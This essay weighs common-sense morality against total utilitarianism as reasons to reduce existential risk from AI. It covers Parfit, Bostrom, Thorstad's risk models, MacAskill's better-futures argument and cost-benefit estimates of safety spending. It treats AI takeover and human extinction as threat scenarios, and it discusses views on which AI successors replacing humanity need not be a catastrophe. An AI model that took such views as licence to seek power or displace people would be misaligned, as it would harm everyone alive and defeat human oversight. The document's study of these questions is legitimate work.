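# Common-Sense Morality and Total Utilitarianism in Arguments for Reducing Existential Risk from AI

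## The question, and the two moral starting points

Some AI researchers and philosophers believe that future AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. People who want to reduce that risk give two kinds of moral reason. One is the ordinary thought that it would be terrible if everybody died and humanity came to an end. The other comes from total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of the welfare in them and so gives great weight to the very large number of beings who could live in the future. The two reasons often support the same policies, and people often offer them together. But they rest on different premises, and they can support different policies if AI systems might outlast humanity, or if making AI safe would take longer than people now alive have left to live.

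In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He asked which gap is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the 100% war. He expected most people to choose the first, and Stefan Schubert (2018) reported in *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism* that experiments later confirmed this. Parfit himself thought the second gap was "very much greater".

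The answer depends on what one counts. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and the total war kills another 80 million. Someone who counts deaths will therefore find the step from peace to the 99% war 99 times as bad as the step from there to extinction.

Human extinction would also prevent future people from living. The astronomer Carl Sagan once calculated that about 500 trillion people are still to come if humanity lasts another 10 million years, with a steady population and lifetimes of 100 years. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) repeats the figure in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. If the 80 million survivors of the 99% war rebuild, most of those people will live, but if there are no survivors, none will. Counting these future lives, the last 1% of deaths leads to the loss of more than 60,000 times as many lives as the first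 99%. This assumes that the survivors really would recover, and that a life never lived is a loss in something like the way that a life cut short is. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the second assumption.

Parfit's argument used a longer timescale than Sagan's. He pointed out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second.

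He added that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, following the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, would agree because extinction would prevent future happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would agree because they care about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie ahead. So a person can think the lost future is the worst part of extinction without being a utilitarian.

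Torres calls the two sides of this disagreement "equivalence views" and "further-loss views". On equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because of what will never happen as a result. Nearly everyone on both sides accepts that the deaths would be dreadful.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

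Human extinction, in the narrow sense, happens when the last member of the species *Homo sapiens* dies, whether or not other intelligent beings live on. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns compares this to the dodo, which became extinct when the last dodo died.

Several writers on the subject use "human" more broadly. Torres quotes a definition by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that includes any descendants, even non-biological ones, with at least our moral status. (A being has moral status, and is a "moral patient", if its interests count for its own sake.) Under this definition, an AI system could kill every person on Earth without causing "human extinction", provided it counted as our descendant and had at least our moral status. Two people can then agree that humanity must not go extinct while one wants to preserve *Homo sapiens* and the other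 wants to replace it with something better. The narrow sense avoids this confusion and leaves open how bad extinction would be, which is the question in dispute.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of the value the long-term future could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) explains why defining it simply as extinction would be a mistake. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only *premature* extinction could count as one. The future can also go badly wrong while humans survive. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to rule the world permanently. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species survives, but without complex language, art or science,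 and she suspects many people would say humanity had ended.

Extinction can also occur without an existential catastrophe, at least on some views, and AI differs from other threats in this respect. If an asteroid killed everyone, civilisation would end too, because no other species now on Earth has developed technology like ours or has a realistic prospect of settling other planets. If AI systems killed everyone, they might keep the power stations and laboratories running, build new ones, and spread to other planets. Humans would still be extinct, but a civilisation would continue, run by AI successors (AI systems that carry on a civilisation after humans have died out or lost control). Greaves writes that such a replacement "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view", provided that the successors are intelligent and sentient (able to have good and bad experiences). She adds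 in a note that even AI systems without feelings might preserve the value of the future if they created large numbers of other beings with good lives.

| Event | Does the human species end? | Does the future lose most of its value? |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | Yes, if the future would have been good |
| AI systems kill everyone, and a vast population of successors has good lives | Yes | Not on an impartial count of welfare |
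| AI systems kill everyone, feel nothing, and create nobody who does | Yes | Yes, if the future would have been good |
| A permanent world tyranny keeps people in misery | No | Yes |

Writers on AI risk handle the second row in different ways. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts extinction as existential on the stated assumption that it would also eliminate the relevant prospects for humanity's future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes it a separate premise that it would be an existential catastrophe if nearly all humans permanently and unintentionally lost power to AI systems, and grants that this premise can be questioned. It also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* did much to popularize the term "existential risk", as saying that "humanity" in his definition includes any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. The definition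 therefore doesn't settle whether an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe. That claim needs an argument, and a few utilitarians doubt that the argument succeeds.

### Total utilitarianism

On the total utilitarian view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare over all beings who ever live, counted impartially. If *w*₁ is the lifetime welfare of one being, *w*₂ that of another, and so on through all *n* beings who ever live, the value of an outcome is

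*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ

A life with more good than bad in it raises *V*, and a life with more bad than good lowers it.

The formula combines four claims that one can accept or reject separately. The first is that only welfare counts in itself, so knowledge, beauty and the survival of a species matter only when they affect someone's welfare. The second is that welfare adds up, so enough small benefits to many can outweigh a grave loss to a few. The third is that everyone counts equally, so a stranger's pain matters as much as a daughter's, and so does an AI system's, if AI systems can suffer. The fourth is that possible future beings count, so creating a happy person makes the outcome better, just as improving an existing person's life does.

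Utilitarians need not accept this last claim. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists four elements that all utilitarian theories share: welfarism, aggregationism, impartiality, and consequentialism (the claim that one ought always to promote overall value). Classical utilitarians add the total view of population.

Whether utilitarians rank outcomes by total or average welfare can change which policy they choose. Suppose 8 billion people must choose between two policies. Under *Spend*, each of them has a lifetime welfare of 50 units, nobody has children, and humanity ends peacefully when they die. Under *Save*, each has only 40 units, but another hundred generations of 8 billion follow, also at 40 units each. Total welfare is 400 billion units under *Spend* and 32,320 billion under *Save*, about eighty times as much, so a total utilitarian will choose *Save*. A utilitarian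 who ranks outcomes by average welfare will choose *Spend*, since 50 is more than 40.

The sum can be negative, so total utilitarianism favours human survival only if the future contains more good than bad. Animals count too, and Greaves mentions authors who think humanity's early end would be an improvement even by total utilitarian standards, because of what humans do to other species.

### Common-sense morality and the person-affecting view

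Common-sense morality is harder to state. It covers the moral judgments most people make before theorising, and some of the most familiar concern special ties, limits on harming, and how much we owe strangers. For example, parents should do more for their own child than for someone else's. A surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. A person who gives a tenth of her income to charity has done well, and others should not demand that she keep giving until she is as poor as the people she helps.

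Under common-sense morality, causing human extinction is clearly and seriously wrong, because killing billions of people wrongs every one of them. What comes afterwards makes little difference. A murderer who raises a happier child in his victim's place has not made up for the murder, and most people would probably view an AI takeover similarly, however pleasant our successors' lives were.

These judgments are related but don't amount to a theory. No single rule generates them, and there is no agreed way to weigh them when they conflict, such as when a duty to one's children competes with a duty to people a thousand years from now. Total utilitarianism settles such conflicts by adding up the wellbeing each option would produce, even if nobody can do the calculation. Common-sense morality may give no answer, or several. Parfit thought this part of morality defective and argued that our reasons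 for acting should become more impersonal. The philosopher Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, disagreed strongly, particularly with Parfit's claim that common-sense morality "fails in its own terms".

The person-affecting view is one way to make part of common sense precise. It holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, *Spend* is better than *Save*. The 8 billion people alive now are worse off under *Save*, and the 800 billion who would come later exist only if the present generation chooses *Save*, so their welfare does not count in its favour. The view matches a common intuition that we wrong nobody by failing to conceive them. It is also compatible with a kind of utilitarianism. Torres describes how the philosopher Jan Narveson combines the two and concludes that we have no obligation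 to perpetuate humanity if everyone freely decides against having children. Sidgwick, who did count possible people, held that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

The person-affecting view can conflict with common sense, however, as a case from Parfit shows. A society adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later, killing many people. But the policy also changes who meets whom and when they conceive their children, so by then everyone alive is someone who would never have existed under a safer policy. If the victims' lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for any of them. Most people still think the society should have chosen differently, and a strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why.

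There are other ways to systematise common sense, and they can lead to opposing views about extinction. Some philosophers hold that we have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen presents this as a main alternative to counting future lives. On this view, we have reason to regret even a peaceful, voluntary extinction, without adding up the value of future lives. Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. According to Torres, Finneron-Burns concludes from this approach that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on the people alive at the time.

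### Value, policy and persuasion

People who disagree about AI risk often mix up the questions of why extinction would be bad, what to do about AI, and what to say to persuade others. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

Mogensen distinguishes how good an outcome is from what we ought to do, and he does not assume that we must always bring about the best outcome. This distinction matters for AI successors because someone could believe that a world of happy AIs would contain more welfare than a human one and still think it wrong to build them if they would kill us, since killing people is wrong even when it increases total welfare.

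Policy also depends on facts that moral theories don't supply, especially the probability of disaster and the cost of preventing it. Torres cites Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (roughly, AI with the wrong goals) within a century, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95% for annihilation. People who agree about how bad extinction would be could reach quite different conclusions about policy depending on which estimate they accept. It is also possible to support the same policy despite disagreeing about the ethics or the probabilities. Torres holds an equivalence view and doubts the arguments that AI will kill everyone, but still supports efforts to prevent catastrophes that could cause extinction, because such catastrophes would involve suffering and death.

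Parfit believed that the risky energy policy would be worse for nobody, but he wrote that this conclusion should, if possible, be concealed from the people who decide about nuclear energy. He thought they would be more likely to choose rightly if they falsely believed that the policy was against the interests of its future victims. One may well object to the concealment, but whether an argument persuades people is still a separate question from whether it is sound, so a campaigner's choice of argument is poor evidence of which reason is better.

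Total utilitarians usually think extinction would be bad mostly because of the future lives it would prevent. This is a common route to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the main one. Some other utilitarians reply that AI successors might live those lives in our place. People who take a person-affecting view compare the deaths AI might cause with the lives it might lengthen, which can favour either speeding up AI or delaying it, depending on the numbers. Those who rely on common-sense morality can condemn the killing of everyone alive without estimating the far future, but they still have to explain how much the living should give up to make it less likely. A few "pro-extinctionists", in Torres's term, think the world would be better without us, though almost all of them oppose using murder to bring that about.

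## The total utilitarian case: the value of future lives

Sagan's figure of 500 trillion future people assumed a steady population for ten million years. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) asked how many people there could be if our descendants settled other stars. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10²³ could be alive at once, more than ten trillion times the present population. If computers could run human minds, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ of them, based on Bostrom's estimates that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a brain performs about 10¹⁷.

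Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore means 10²³ fewer lives on the cautious count and 10³⁸ fewer on the other. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss per second is roughly 3 × 10¹³ lives on the first count and 3 × 10²⁸ on the second. Bostrom gives "over 10¹³" for the first and rounds the second up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, because a delay only postpones the settlement of space, whereas an existential catastrophe prevents it. He thought that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose the galaxies stay usable for a billion years and yield value at a steady rate. Raising the probability of success by one percentage point is then worth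 a hundredth of that value, or ten million years' worth. A delay of ten million years loses at most that much, and less if success was uncertain anyway. Galaxies last for billions of years, so his figure is sound. A delay of a few decades hardly matters by comparison, provided it doesn't add to the risk. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

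### The premises and the arithmetic

The argument has four premises: the future could contain a vast number of lives, those lives would be good on balance, adding good lives makes the world better, and people today can change the odds that humanity survives long enough for those lives to exist.

Moral philosophers dispute the claim about adding lives more than any other. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, calls it controversial and points out that longtermists can also appeal to improving lives that will exist in any case. The utilitarians Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, quoted in the newsletter Future Matters, think that reducing extinction risk would often be highly cost-effective even if a possible life had relatively low value, because there could be so many. That reply works if a possible life has any value above zero, but it fails on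 the person-affecting view, which gives possible lives no value.

Bostrom worked the sum with smaller numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He supposed that humanity never leaves Earth and that a billion people live here at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so a cut in risk of that size is worth

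10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation, or a hundred million.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use this kind of sum to compare ways to spend money. They define the far future as everything from about a century from now onwards. Their benchmark is a charity that distributes malaria bednets and saves a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They argue that if the best spending on the far future does many times more good than that, strong longtermism is true of how a society should use its resources.

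They grant that the expected effects of some decisions fade with time, but deny that this is true of everything a society could spend money on. Their counterexamples involve what they call persistent states. Extinction is permanent, and a humanity that survives its present dangers may last a very long time, so an action that makes one of these states more likely and the other less likely will still matter in a million years.

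Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the number of future lives range from 10¹⁴, if humanity stays on Earth for as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. The largest scenarios contribute most of the expected number of lives, even if they are unlikely. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the galaxy adds 10³² expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate, and repeat the calculations with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust speculation about space and digital minds. The lowest estimate requires little optimism, since a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at ten billion lives per century is enough to reach it, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper explains.

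| What $100 buys, in expected lives | If 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risk from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, only spending on AI beats bednets, so the cautious version of the argument depends on the AI row. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century is at least 0.1%, and that a billion well-spent dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for estimates of this kind. But their estimate could be 4,000 times too high and the money would still do as much good as bednets.

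### Thorstad's objection

These calculations multiply a small reduction in risk by the value of the entire possible future. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this is a mistake, because humanity would still face later dangers after surviving one. Similarly, someone who avoids a fatal car crash at thirty gains only the years she would live before something else killed her.

In *High risk, low reward*, he examines a simple model that Toby Ord devised. Every century that humanity completes has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity completes this century with probability 1 − *r*, this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

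*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like ours. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks alone. Every term in the sum contains one factor of (1 − *r*) for getting through this century, and the cut raises that factor to 1 − (1 − *f*)*r*. What multiplies it is *v*[1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …], which equals *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

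[1 − (1 − *f*)*r*] × *v*/*r* − (1 − *r*) × *v*/*r* = *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The risk *r* cancels out because, when it is high, halving it removes more danger but the future that follows is shorter by the same factor. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk starts at 20% or at 2%, and eliminating it is worth one century. Neither value depends on how many people the galaxy could hold.

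In this model, a higher existential risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, though many people who want to reduce the risk also think it is high and might expect that it would. If we measure reductions in percentage points instead of fractions, a higher risk weakens the case, because a cut of one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

Under these assumptions, Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives falls to 50. His scenario has a billion lives per century. If each century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one secures an expected five billion lives, rather than the 10¹⁶ Bostrom counted. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is therefore worth 50 lives.

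Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false, since "risk" could mean the total risk over the whole billion years. But on that reading, the reduction in risk is far larger than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century must fall to about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, but his formula gives 1.8.) This is around 100,000 times lower than the 15 to 20% that many longtermists estimate for this century, and it is hard to see how anyone alive could achieve such a reduction.

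The same correction changes the case for preparing for pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill took their figures from a study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%. Using one of three methods, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a 20% total risk per century and assumed that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. These changes raised the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

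One objection is that later centuries could be much better than ours, or have many more people in them. *High risk, low reward* allows for this. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, the gain from the cut is *fv*/*r*. If it grows with the square of that number, the gain is *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². At 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.5*v* or 4.5*v*. At 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth 50*v* or almost 50,000*v*. Growth can therefore make the cut astronomically valuable, but only for people who think the long-run risk is low.

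Thorstad also doubts that the future population will be large. He cites a projection by the demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that, if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Such a forecast is hard to trust over a thousand years, and Thorstad himself invites readers to be uncertain about it. He also leaves out digital minds, which account for most of the lives in the largest estimates.

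### If the danger is temporary

In the simple model, the risk stays the same forever. Many longtermists think that the present is unusually dangerous and that humanity will be much safer if it gets through the next century or two. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Sagan's, and considers it the best reply to his objection.

Suppose the danger lasts *n* centuries at risk *r* per century, and the risk then drops permanently to a lower level *s*. Reaching safety is worth *W* = *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

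*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ] + *fr*(1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹*W*

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which never exceeds *v*. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and this product can be very large. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when that risk is 20%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
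|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the risk stays very low afterward. Recovering Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives requires stronger assumptions than any in the table. The danger would have to end with this century, and the risk would then have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

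*High risk, low reward* considers several reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the most feared risks come from new technology, and it assumes that societies spend optimally. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would probably not be much of an obstacle to a hostile superintelligence that had conquered Earth.

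Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, because he thinks it needs more space than a paper allows. For people worried about AI, this is the most important version of the reply. If most of the risk comes from the first systems that are much more capable than humans, it may be concentrated in a single transition. If that transition goes safely, the systems could then help prevent engineered pandemics and wars. In *Better Futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill describes how a social order might become stable for a very long time, for example because AI systems enforce its institutions or because no disruptive technologies remain to be invented. He adds that a constant risk of collapse, however small, makes collapse certain eventually, so a social order could last forever only if its risk of collapse kept falling, and faster than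 in inverse proportion to the time elapsed.

None of this makes the fall in risk likely, but a total utilitarian doesn't need it to be. If she gives a 1% chance to the scenario that yields Bostrom's figure, the tiny cut in risk he considers is still worth about a million lives in expectation. Thorstad's model shows that her case depends on this scenario. The less probable she thinks it is, the more she relies on small chances of enormous value, which many people think are a poor guide to action.

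### Survival or a better future

Bostrom called it a weak (that is, undemanding) assumption that future lives would be worth living, since most people think present lives are, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could presumably provide decent conditions. But it might not choose to provide them for everyone, particularly animals or digital minds, and if the average future life were bad, the sums above would become negative.

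A future can also be good and still fall far short of what was possible. MacAskill (2025) therefore argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. In *The basic case for better futures* (2025), he and the economist Philip Trammell approximate the expected value of the future as *Surviving* multiplied by *Flourishing*. *Surviving* is the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach.

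MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that is 10% as good as it could be, which he says is close to his own view. Eliminating the risk to survival would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Because the future would be only 10% as good as it could be, the expected gain is 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, with survival still at 80%, would add 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

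The factor of 36 compares complete solutions to the two problems, which nobody can achieve. The gap is narrower for small improvements. With the same numbers, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight of Surviving, so survival work is still the better choice if a point of Surviving is more than eight times easier to gain. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority. His suggestions include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient, and settling how to govern space and what rights digital beings should have.

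Later extinction also lowers Flourishing in this model, because *Surviving* covers only near-term catastrophes. If every later century were as dangerous as Thorstad's pessimist believes, humanity could expect to realise only a tiny share of the best feasible future, and making later centuries safer would be one of the main ways to increase that share.

The disagreement has since turned to "maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the rule would make sense if likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, but they think many futures lie in between. According to Forethought's summary, this is because values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and people can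 influence which ones do.

In the discussion of *Against Maxipok* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it could have been. These lock-ins would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under maxipok. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that wastes it. That would lose half the value, which is an enormous amount but not most of it.

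This dispute is partly about the definition of existential catastrophe, which usually includes a future permanently limited to 10% of its potential, even if everyone in it is happy. But there is still a practical choice between preventing extinction and improving the future humanity would have if it survived, because work on the first may do little for the second. MacAskill's division also depends on a judgment about AI. He places misaligned takeover among the futures of roughly zero value, but a utilitarian who expects the AIs to have good lives would count it differently.

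## The common-sense case: the deaths of everyone alive and the end of humanity

If an AI system killed everyone tomorrow, about eight billion people would die. That is reason enough to prevent it, even for someone who sees no value in possible future lives or who distrusts arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by numbers as large as 10²⁴. Many people think the end of humanity would be a further loss, along with the end of nearly everything people have tried to build or pass on. Neither reason involves adding up future welfare, but the two have different implications for how much a society should spend on safety and for whether an AI takeover that spared everyone's life would be a disaster.

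### Counting only people alive now

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give the most detailed argument based only on the deaths of people alive today. They apply cost-benefit analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Governments use this method to compare a policy's cost with what those affected would pay for its benefits. Shulman and Thornley object that the usual longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so they work out what the US government should spend even if future generations don't matter at all.

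They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take their probabilities for the next hundred years from Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The chance of a catastrophe this century is then about 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant.

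The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe this decade would kill at least five in every nine. Each American's chance of dying in one is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%. Some Americans will die of other causes first, which brings the average down to about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley put a price on reducing that risk by using the value of a statistical life, the total a group would pay for small cuts in risk that prevent one expected death in the group. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, the value of a statistical life is $7 million. Economists find out what people would pay by asking them (stated preferences) or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work (revealed preferences). The US Department of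 Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

Shulman and Thornley then propose measures that they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they price come to about $320 billion. Most of this would pay for defences against pandemics, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Research on AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion.

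They assume that the package would cut the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would then fall by at least 0.055 points. With a population of 330 million and the lowest official value of a life, this gives

0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion, so the package is worth its cost for their sake alone. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per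 life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest part of the argument. To support it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgment that nobody can test. But the AI research would be worth funding even if its effect were much smaller. At $646 billion for a 0.1-point reduction in risk, spending $10 billion on AI research pays off if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 65,000.

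### If the risk is smaller, or the money does less

Ord published his estimates in 2020. Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, cites a larger 2024 survey of more than 2,500 researchers. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. Even this survey is older than today's most capable systems, but its results give little reason to change Ord's figure for AI.

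A change in timing would matter more. Shulman and Thornley spread the risk evenly over a century, while Jones assumes it arrives in about ten years and also tries five and twenty. The table below shows Shulman and Thornley's calculation with other figures for AI, under their most cautious assumptions and with the package always removing the same share of the risk, about 5%.

| Risk from AI | Risk of global catastrophe this decade | An American's risk of dying in one | Value of the package |
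|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over a century (original figure) | 1.85% | 1% | $646 billion |
| 5% over a century | 1.3% | 0.7% | $460 billion |
| 1% over a century | 0.9% | 0.5% | $320 billion |
| 10%, all in the next twenty years | 5.9% | 3% | $2.1 trillion |

If the risk from AI is only 1%, the package is no longer worth $400 billion on these assumptions, although it easily is on the ones Shulman and Thornley prefer. If the danger comes early, the package is worth over three times as much as they calculated.

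But the AI figures are probably too high for this purpose. Ord's 10% is for an existential catastrophe of any kind, and the 2022 survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction. Some of the outcomes included in these estimates would leave most people alive, yet Shulman and Thornley count all of them as killing at least five billion.

Jones asks how much society should spend on AI risk, again counting only people now alive. He begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans and which the country gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP to limit. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per capita.

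How much of that sum people should actually spend depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of this risk. He values the remaining life of an average American at that point at about 120 years of consumption. The removable half of the risk therefore has an expected cost of

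1% × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6

of a year's GDP. Jones also assumes that spending one whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. With ten years in which to spend, the first dollar then buys roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 dollars' worth of safety. Later dollars buy less, and giving them up hurts more, so there is a best level of spending. When even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, that level is zero.

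| Jones's assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

The best level of spending can fall when spending is more effective, because less money is enough. If a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the best level falls to 12.5% of GDP. Jones also ran ten million simulations with a risk somewhere between zero and 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

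These percentages are hard to take literally. In the US, 15.8% of GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, and it is unclear whether AI safety research could make good use of even a hundredth of that. Jones had no record of past spending from which to measure its effectiveness, so he assumed a wide range of values. In an interview with Dave Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact number. His more modest claim, that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he tried, is easier to believe.

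Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find a similarly large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They calculate that even with the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low risk estimates, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But that figure is the value of making a good outcome certain, which nobody knows how to do.

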